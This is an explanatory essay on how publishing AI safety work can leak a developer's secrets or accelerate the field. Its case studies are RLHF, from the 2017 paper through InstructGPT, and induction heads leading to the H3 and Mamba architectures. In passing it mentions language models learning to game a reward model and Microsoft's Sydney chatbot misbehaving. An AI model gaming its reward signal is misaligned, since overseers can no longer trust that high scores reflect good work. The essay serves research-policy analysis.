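# Two Worries About Publishing AI Safety Research: Giving Away a Laboratory's Secrets and Speeding Up the Field

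## The two worries and how to tell them apart

Companies that build advanced AI systems also employ safety researchers, who look for ways to keep a model honest, test it for dangerous abilities and study what goes on inside it. They publish much of this work, which lets outside scientists check it and other companies adopt it, but some of it never leaves the company. A developer that holds back a safety paper often has two worries. One is that competitors would learn something they don't know. The other is that the paper would help everyone, including the developer, build more powerful AI.

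In a hypothetical case, a safety team at a leading AI company has found a way to train a chatbot to admit when it does not know an answer, and drafts a paper about it. The draft gives the training recipe and the model's size. It also reports that the model unexpectedly solves many more mathematics problems after the training. The last chapter gives scores for a stronger model that the company has not yet released. The company's internal reviewer rejects the draft, saying that it would show competitors how the company trains its models and would speed up the whole field.

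These objections apply to different parts of the draft. The model's size is a secret that a competitor would like to know, but that one number probably wouldn't help anyone much in building a better system. The recipe would help anyone who trains models, and just as much if it came from a university with no secrets to lose. So the team could partly address the objection about competitors by removing the size, but that wouldn't address the objection about speeding up the field.

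### Definitions

*Proprietary disclosure* means telling competitors something a developer keeps secret, such as a training method, a model's size or an unreleased result, whether or not they can use it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm, defines a "competitiveness hazard" as the risk that a competitor will obtain information that strengthens it and so weakens one's own position. A firm losing its intellectual property to another firm is a special case. The hazard doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In Bostrom's example, a job applicant loses out to a rival who knew more.

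*Field advance* means making AI more capable in general. A publication can do this by helping the first developer reach a given level of capability sooner, or by helping more developers reach it soon after. This can happen without any company losing ground to another. People who worry about field advance think the world needs time to learn how to control very capable systems, and that faster progress leaves less of it. A gain that comes as a side effect of safety research, like the extra mathematics problems in the imagined draft, is usually called a *capabilities externality*.

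*Capability demonstration* means showing how capable a system is without saying how its makers built it. The draft's last chapter, which gives only scores, is an example, and it raises both worries. Scores for an unreleased model are secret until someone publishes them, so publishing them is also a proprietary disclosure. The scores can also advance the field, although they contain no method, because an engineer who knows that something can be done knows which line of work is worth funding. Bostrom points out in the 2011 catalogue that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

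### Misuse and embarrassment

Much of the older debate about publishing AI research concerned misuse, which is separate from both of these worries. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. They considered only harms from direct, intentional use of a technology and set aside structural risks such as military instability and unemployment. Their main example was GPT-2, a program that writes text. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the larger versions' trained weights, the numbers needed to run the program, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake product reviews and fake news.

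A fraudster can misuse such weights without being a competitor or making AI more capable. With field advance, the trouble comes from competent, well-meaning developers who use a published method as its inventors intended. A rule written to catch misuse could therefore allow the imagined honesty paper, because a chatbot that admits when it doesn't know something is hard to use for crime.

Embarrassment is separate from both worries. If the draft also recorded how often the company's current product makes up its answers, newspapers would print the figure and customers might leave, but a competitor would learn nothing that could help it build its own product. Bostrom's typology lists "embarrassment hazard" separately from the competitiveness hazard. A company may call both commercial harm, so it helps to ask each time what exactly a competitor would learn.

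Two ideas from Shevlane and Dafoe are still useful well beyond misuse. The first, "counterfactual possession", is whether the person one worries about would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it alone or hearing it from someone else. A publication's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with not publishing, can be far smaller than the importance of its contents suggests. The second idea is a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to have made it themselves. Within a release, a scientific insight matters most to strong groups that had narrowly missed it, while ready-made code matters most to weaker groups, because strong ones could reconstruct the code from the paper.

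They also say that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what choice they would want to see "rolled out across the whole field". This seems right for harms that everyone shares, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is much less convincing for trade secrets. A company whose secret is about to come out elsewhere has little left to protect, and it can decide by considering only its own position.

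### What others have separated

Six years after the catalogue, Bostrom (2017) returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, this time considering only AI. He argued that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and that a developer can be open in one while staying closed in another. He judged each dimension separately.

Bostrom was doubtful about openness in science and source code. It would probably speed up AI somewhat, and it would make the race between developers closer, since they would all be working with the same algorithms. He considered openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided it did not lead to too much openness of the other kinds. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It lets governments and the public see what is coming and prepare for it, but in a simple model by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl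 Shulman, more of it made the race worse on average, even when it revealed nothing that helped anyone design a system.

The proviso matters a great deal because Bostrom's scheme sorts pieces of information, and a single paper usually contains several. The imagined honesty paper describes a safety method that is also a training recipe, and it reports a capability, so all three of his verdicts apply to it.

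Bostrom also distinguished the speed of AI progress from the closeness of the race, and he thought closeness mattered more. He expected small increases in openness to have only a modest influence on speed. He saw a serious danger in the loss of a comfortable *lead*, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, because a developer with a close rival cannot pause to make its system safe. In 2017, the big companies still routinely presented their latest work at conferences. Where developers share less, a single publication may well reveal more that is new, which would make his low estimate of the effect on speed less certain.

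*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by a group centred on Oxford, draws similar distinctions for governments. It lists the risks a country runs when it works on AI safety with a rival, as the United States might with China. Joint research could advance the global *frontier*, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. The paper mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, as a safety technique that also improves performance. Joint research could also help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

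Their terms don't match the companies' exactly. By "sensitive information" they chiefly mean secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. The risk on their list closest to proprietary disclosure is that of helping the rival catch up. Even their account of the global frontier involves some rivalry, since they say that a country that wanted to be the only one to benefit would not welcome a gain for all. However, they add that the risk of advancing dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and harmful uses) can be a reason not to pursue a line of research "even unilaterally". Since a country working alone has nobody to leak secrets to, this is a worry about advancing the field that does not depend on a competitor.

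Their review of research areas includes cases where one risk is greater than the other. Methods for proving how much computing power went into a training run probably have no bearing on frontier capabilities, but inspectors who visit a data centre to check such a claim could learn details of its hardware and security. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, are unlikely to advance the frontier directly, although a hard test can become a target for developers. They would guard the techniques for getting the best performance out of a model under test, which the methods section of a safety evaluation can reveal even when the results are harmless. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and was later added to the standing instructions of some models.

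### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps here. All the numbers are invented. Two developers are working towards the same level of capability. If nobody publishes anything, the leader will reach it in 24 months and the follower in 33, so the lead is 9 months. Now consider three events, each taken alone:

- (a) The leader publishes a method that it already uses. This saves the follower 4 months and the leader none.
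- (b) A university publishes a method that neither developer has. This saves both of them 4 months.
- (c) The size of the leader's model leaks out. This saves nobody any time.

| Event | Leader arrives (months) | Follower arrives (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| (a) Leader's own method | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| (b) University's method | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| (c) Leaked model size | 24 | 33 | 9 |

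In general, if a publication saves the leader *l* months and the follower *f* months, the first arrival comes at 24 − *l* months and the lead becomes 9 + *l* − *f* months, as long as the leader stays ahead. The date of first arrival depends on the time the leader saves, and the lead depends on the difference between the two savings, so a publication can change one without changing the other.

From the follower's side, (a) and (b) look identical: it saves 4 months and arrives at month 29. The whole difference lies with the leader. In (a) the leader has given away nearly half its lead, while the frontier is where it would have been. In (b) no company's secret has come out, and the most capable system in the world exists 4 months sooner. Event (c) is a proprietary disclosure all the same, because the leader was keeping the number secret. Competitors might use it to guess at the leader's costs.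 (That it saves no time at all is a stipulation. A real leak of this sort might save a follower a few failed experiments.)

The leader can use its lead to make its AI system controllable. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom imagines that this takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. If nothing is published, the leader can do that work and finish at month 30, three months before the follower arrives. After (b), it finishes at month 26, again three months ahead. After (a), it would finish at month 30, but the follower would have arrived at month 29. The disclosure in (a) looked like a purely commercial loss, but it would also take away the leader's chance to pause for this work without being overtaken.

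#### Indirect effects

The table includes only the time that a publication saves directly. Indirect effects can turn (a) into a field advance, even measured by when the first laboratory arrives. Once the leader's method is public, people at the follower and at universities will improve on it. If they publish their improvements, the leader can use them and arrive at month 23, say, instead of 24.

The leader may also hurry, since having its lead cut from 9 months to 5 gives it reason to spend more and test less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, one disclosure could lead to fewer later, and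 the public would know less about what the racing developers were doing.

Publishing can also slow the field down, because a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and may invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom reviewed the economic literature on this and found it inconclusive. He guessed that openness chosen by a single developer speeds up progress, but left open whether openness forced on everyone by law or custom would do so. The table's entries on direct effects are therefore much more certain than any claim about later effects.

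Field advance also includes raising the number of developers that reach a level soon after the first. Here "soon" means within six months, a figure as arbitrary as the others. With nothing published, only one developer is at the level six months after the first arrival. After (a) there are two, but after (b) there is still only one because the follower remains nine months behind. With ten followers instead of one, (a) could matter a great deal.

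Whether it should matter depends on what one fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the spread of powerful AI as a danger in its own right, partly because every additional actor capable of frontier development makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. Bostrom similarly argues that in a large enough pool of competitors, at least one will probably proceed without adequate safeguards. Anyone who accepts this has to count (a) as a field advance. Someone who cares only about when the first powerful system appears should count it as one only to the extent that its indirect effects bring that date forward.

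### What each motive predicts

Developers seldom have to prove why they withheld something, and their stated reasons are weak evidence of their actual ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Fear of speeding up the field would work equally well as an excuse. What developers do is better evidence, because one protecting its secrets would sometimes act differently from one trying not to speed up the field.

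The two worries differ most clearly over details that are secret but useless. A developer guarding its secrets will remove the size of a model, the number of chips used to train it and the name of the company that supplied the data. A developer concerned only about the pace of the field would have no objection to publishing any fact that really was as useless as the leaked number in (c).

The opposite case is a useful method that a company can publish without losing any advantage. Suppose its safety team discovers a way to train a kind of robot that the company does not make and never will. Publishing the method would bring the team credit, and Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A company that cared only about its secrets would therefore publish, while one worried about speeding up the field would withhold the method if it was good enough to do that.

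A harder test is what the developer does with a method it decides not to publish. In the invented example, if the leader discovers the method of (b) itself, uses it and tells nobody, the leader arrives at month 20 and the follower at month 33. The lead grows to 13 months, and the first arrival still comes 4 months earlier, as it did when the university told everyone. Secrecy holds the follower back, which is useful if the number of capable developers matters, but it doesn't slow the frontier. To do that, the developer would have to leave the method unused or not look for it.

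Embargoes do not separate the two motives very sharply. An *embargo* is a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to publish it. A three-month embargo can delay other people's progress by three months at most, and not at all if nobody would have used the method before it ended. That limit is the same for both motives, but the value of the delay differs. A company launching a product in the spring may need the secret only until then, and may have moved on to something better by the time the paper appears. Somebody who thinks the world needs years to prepare gains very little from a few months. Bostrom observed that if the critical stage is reasonably far off, whatever anyone releases now will have spread widely by the time it comes. Close to that stage, a few months could matter a good deal, as in his example of the six months of control work, and a short embargo would then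 suit either motive.

The two motives have opposite effects on capability demonstrations. A company that wants only to protect its secrets has good reason to show what its systems can do, because customers, investors and potential hires want to see it. It will publish the scores but not the method, although it may withhold an unreleased model's results until the launch. A developer worried about speeding up the field would limit demonstrations, even if that meant giving up free publicity, because impressive scores show others what is possible and encourage them to pursue it. It would probably not stop demonstrations altogether, because governments and the public need to know what AI can do in order to prepare, which is why Bostrom called the effects of this kind of openness mixed.

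In the most common situations, the two predictions are the same. A powerful training method that a developer uses and its competitors lack is both a valuable secret and a help to the field, so either motive is reason enough not to publish it. Neither motive is a reason to withhold a test of an old model by a well-known procedure. Even a wish to slow the frontier can be selfish. Bostrom's 2011 catalogue describes a country whose weapons are a generation better than its enemy's, but which cannot keep a secret for longer than a generation. If it introduces new weapons faster, the enemy follows faster and the lead stays the same. Such a country may prefer to advance as slowly as it can while remaining ahead, and so may a company with a comfortable lead.

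## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Publishing a safety method can speed up the whole field without revealing much that any company was keeping secret. RLHF is the best-known possible example. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI systems to do what people intend published the method and showed that it could work at a reasonable cost. Five years later, it helped turn language models, which are programs that produce text, into chatbots that the public wanted to use. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the method's benefits to safety outweighed the harm of speeding up the field.

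### How it works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. This makes it good at continuing a text but unreliable at doing what someone asks. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments on other subjects.

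RLHF trains the model further, using people's opinions of its answers. In the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, people first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Three steps followed:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a score.
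3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point advantage means about 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. In step 2, training changes the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

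Nobody has to read the answers in step 3, so a limited amount of human work can guide a lot of training. But the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and the language model may learn to write answers that score well without being good. To limit this, OpenAI's version lowers the score as the model's answers become less like those of the earlier model, which was trained only to imitate people.

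### The 2017 paper

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that played old Atari video games, rather than language models. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the robot or player was still training, so people kept judging its latest behaviour. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, one program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong without ever trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

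Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Training with human feedback beat ordinary training on one driving game, but the program never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

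Very little of this was secret, or even new in principle. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their basic approach followed research published in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons came from another 2012 paper. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. They also showed that it was cheap, with an Atari experiment needing an estimated $25 or so of computing and $36 of labour at the American minimum wage.

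A competitor could therefore have known the idea already, but could not have known that it was affordable. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The paper gave them a reason to change their minds. The paper can't have given OpenAI or DeepMind much of an advantage over the other, since their researchers wrote it together.

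### InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers then applied RLHF to language, publishing papers in 2019 and 2020 on training models to summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The first stage, imitation, used about 13,000 requests. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking produced far more data than asking about one pair at a time. The last stage used another 31,000 requests and no human labels.

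The best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. A few worked examples before each request improved GPT-3's answers, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time, against 41%).

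These figures measure how well contractors thought the models did what customers wanted, so they don't mean that the small model was more capable in general. On several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, RLHF initially made the models worse, and the researchers recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. RLHF seems mainly to have made existing abilities easier to use.

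Knowing how to do that was still very valuable. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this training was better than spending more on a larger model. Any company that owned a language model could act on that conclusion.

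Competitors also learned from the paper how much data OpenAI had used, the size of the reward model (6 billion parameters, because larger ones could be unstable) and the remedy for the lower test scores. The paper also reported what OpenAI's customers were asking for. In one sample, 46% of the requests were for generating text, 12% were open-ended questions and 11% were for brainstorming. Few outsiders could have known these details, but the method itself was already public, and Ouyang and colleagues described their work as a direct application of it. OpenAI kept the models' weights and its collection of human judgements private.

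### Did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. That month, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The best statement of the opposing case is in the comments, where one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

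Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and the other by imitation, and called the difference between them modest. The comparison is imperfect because the imitation model also used human feedback, learning from answers that people had rated highly, and the two models may have had different training data.

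The InstructGPT experiment is a more direct comparison. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate people. The difference is substantial, but the imitation model had only 13,000 requests to learn from, and a company that couldn't use RLHF would presumably have collected more. Critics also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that one of them called it "economically unviable". They believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but that was a guess, and others blamed poor data. Still, a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, and RLHF may improve those more than the average answer. The critics probably have the stronger argument on this point.

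#### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF once it became commercially useful. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have done it or found something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also had safety motives, and that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. But DeepMind had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT appeared. Sparrow is also weak evidence of independent discovery, though, because its co-author Geoffrey Irving had earlier built up the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models.

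In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture uses Christiano's post as a dangerous example of the reasoning that advancing capabilities hardly matters when others will soon do the same. Conjecture thinks the harm is much greater than it appears, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the policy one would want the whole field to follow supports the same conclusion.

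If others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety research would still have got its benefits, and one commenter concluded that the work was neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect of any piece of work in most of science and engineering. That's a fair answer, but by the same reasoning, if safety researchers benefited from having RLHF early, giving it to everyone else early did harm.

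#### How much sooner?

In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that the launch of ChatGPT, regardless of RLHF's role in it, had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. His critic thought eight to sixteen weeks was more likely, because the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards building very powerful AI than most investment does. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

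None of these figures was measured, but all are greater than zero, so even Christiano thinks the research sped up the field somewhat. The disagreement is about how much. Both men also suspected that the date mattered less than the number of developers that ChatGPT drew into the race.

Christiano also didn't worry about a few weeks because he expected most useful safety research to happen when AI systems are much closer to being dangerous. He thought researchers couldn't study the most serious failures directly until then. He argued that holding back RLHF would have left people underestimating what language models could do, and that progress would have been more sudden once they found out, cancelling most of the benefit of any delay. One commenter asked why people couldn't agree not to rush at that point. Expecting such restraint seems optimistic, since companies found it hard to hold back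 even in 2022, but Christiano's prediction of a sudden catch-up is also hard to test.

#### What safety research gained

Christiano always saw RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. These methods need the same techniques for learning from expensive human judgements. He also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that few people would be interested in its deeper problems until somebody had made the simple version work.

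He conceded that this had gone less well than he hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on GPT-3. The objection he found most convincing was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. This is a serious concession because his argument weighs the benefits of starting early against the harm of speeding up the field.

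### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic, whose founders included former OpenAI researchers who had worked on GPT-3, took up the same question two months after Christiano. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that people in the field often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since it also makes money, and answers that it was. Anthropic argued that its later safety methods would have been impossible without RLHF. One of these is Constitutional AI, which replaces some of the human judgements used in training with those of an AI system guided by written principles. Anthropic added that more honest models can help with safety research, and that developers may invest more in safety if they see it makes their products more valuable.

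The last of these reasons also explains why RLHF might speed up the field. Companies will quickly adopt a safety method that makes models more valuable because they want the money, and they may spend it on more powerful models. For this reason, *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) treats RLHF as a grey area between safety and capabilities research. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further, arguing that much well-intentioned work on making AI do what people want speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

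RLHF's value as a foundation also depends on what researchers can build on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* grants that RLHF works well on current models but predicts that it will fail on superhuman ones, because people won't be able to tell whether the models' answers are good. Christiano largely agrees that the simple version has this problem, and warned against treating every improvement to RLHF as progress on safety. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest where it cites a specific later method that needed RLHF, as it does with Constitutional AI. Its hope that developers would invest more in safety is much harder to check.

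### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has since also been used to train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this kind of training, which doesn't need a reward model that predicts what people like. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model. The central stage rewarded correct answers, and a later stage added reward models meant to capture human preferences on more general requests.

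RLHF and related methods still matter for work that has no checkable answer, such as writing a tactful letter or deciding when to refuse a request. People often ask chatbots for this kind of work. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, compared with 18% for classification and question answering. AI systems now supply some of the judgements that once came from people. Developers publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to know how much human feedback goes into them.

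The change in training methods makes it harder to credit RLHF directly with the latest gains. It also gives some support to Christiano's view that others would have made similar progress anyway, since developers had a strong reason to use reinforcement learning on language models even without human feedback. It does little to answer the argument about money, because ChatGPT drew investment and new competitors into AI in 2022 and 2023, and the later change in methods did not undo any acceleration that this caused.

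### What the papers cost and what they gave

The 2017 paper disclosed almost nothing proprietary. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a product that depended on RLHF, and their researchers published the result jointly. It resembles the university's method in the worked example, which helped everyone without reducing the leader's lead. The paper gave the field evidence that using human feedback was practical, which researchers relied on for the next five years.

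The 2022 paper hurt OpenAI's competitive position a little more. It gave competitors quantities, costs and facts about customers that they could not easily have found elsewhere, along with a good reason to copy the method. These probably saved them some experiments. But competitors could already read the method in OpenAI's earlier papers, and they would soon have learned from ChatGPT that it was worth using, so publishing probably made only a modest difference.

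ChatGPT caused most of the acceleration in AI that critics blame on RLHF. OpenAI could have released it without publishing the 2022 paper, and it would still have attracted investors and competitors.

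## Induction heads and the H3 language model

RLHF was meant to change how models behave, so it isn't surprising that it made them more useful. Interpretability research only tries to understand them. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out a model's internal calculations step by step, in the hope of one day detecting whether a model is deceiving people. But people who understand a machine can often improve it. In December 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford presented H3, a new kind of language model whose design drew on a discovery Anthropic had published nine months earlier.

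### How an induction head works

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one type of attention head at Anthropic. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and each word is one token. An induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next:

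1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, takes the current token, "cat", and searches for an earlier token that carries a record of "cat". It finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which raises the probability that the model will produce "sat" next.

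The same rule works for any two tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in the training text.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by typing in a few examples. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Switching them off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

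Later work has extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

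Competitors learned very little about Anthropic from the publication of the 2022 discovery. Induction heads form in transformers generally, and anyone with a small transformer can look for them. The paper did not reveal how Anthropic trained its best models or what the company planned to sell. If publication did any harm, it almost certainly did so by advancing the field.

### From induction heads to H3

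Attention is expensive for long texts because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models (SSMs) avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

new state = *A* × old state + *B* × input

output = *C* × new state + *D* × input

Training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* of a state space model (SSM). The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 SSMs were clearly worse than transformers at language.

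To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction head task, a model reads 30 symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". The group chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such abilities explain most in-context learning. The group credited associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

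Existing SSMs did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came just after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. The H3 layer combines two SSMs to supply both:

output = *Q* × SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) × *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three sets of numbers calculated from each token. SSM₁ delays its input by one step, so "a" is still available when the model processes "2" in the example. The first multiplication links the two, and SSM₂ stores the result. When "a" appears again, the final multiplication retrieves "2".

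The one-step delay serves the same function as the earlier head in Anthropic's circuit. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post on the website of H3's co-author Tri Dao, traces the delay to the "smeared" induction heads in Anthropic's work. Olsson and colleagues had altered a transformer so that information from each token carried over to the next, which let even a one-layer model form induction heads. The rest of H3 drew less on interpretability. The multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires, and the group's fast training algorithm was ordinary engineering.

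### How much H3 gained

The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models on the artificial tasks, and the perplexity of larger models (about 125 million parameters) on text from the web. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
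|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (earlier SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Without using attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between the better of the earlier SSMs and the transformer. That is a large improvement for SSMs, due in part to the interpretability work. But H3 still performed slightly worse than the transformer, which everyone was already using.

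The version of H3 that beat the transformer was a hybrid that kept attention in two of its twelve layers. Fu and colleagues built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

However, a hybrid made with Gated State Spaces (GSS) also beat the transformer, although GSS layers had done badly on both artificial tasks. The H3 hybrid beat the GSS hybrid by only 0.2 points. Two ordinary attention layers apparently supplied most of the recall that the H3 layer was designed to provide. The hybrid was fast because it used SSMs, which researchers were already using before induction heads were discovered. Even the largest H3 hybrid was about one sixty-fifth the size of GPT-3, which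 was already two years old, so H3 did not directly advance the frontier.

### H3's descendants

The paper introducing Hyena, a 2023 model that built on H3, also thanked Olsson and colleagues for inspiration. But later that year, *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), by Hazy Research, the Stanford laboratory behind H3, compared 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found that gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena, still struggled to recall information from real text.

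Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu introduced in December 2023, was more competitive. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* quotes their claim that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size. Mamba still has a fixed-size state, so it can't reproduce an arbitrarily long passage word for word.

A later model, Mamba, kept H3's one-step delay in the form of a "short convolution", which mixes each token with a few of those just before it. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested several designs on associative recall. Only transformers and an SSM called Based fully succeeded, with Mamba and another design, DeltaNet, close behind. When the researchers examined Mamba's internals, they found that it performs induction through the short convolution rather than the SSM.

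According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, most of the best-performing linear models, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, now use short convolutions. The post also mentions that RWKV-4, a model from outside the Stanford group, had a similar trick called "token shift". Designers might therefore have found the idea without Anthropic's paper, so the paper may have made little difference even in this case. Mamba-3 itself has other components that seem to serve the same purpose.

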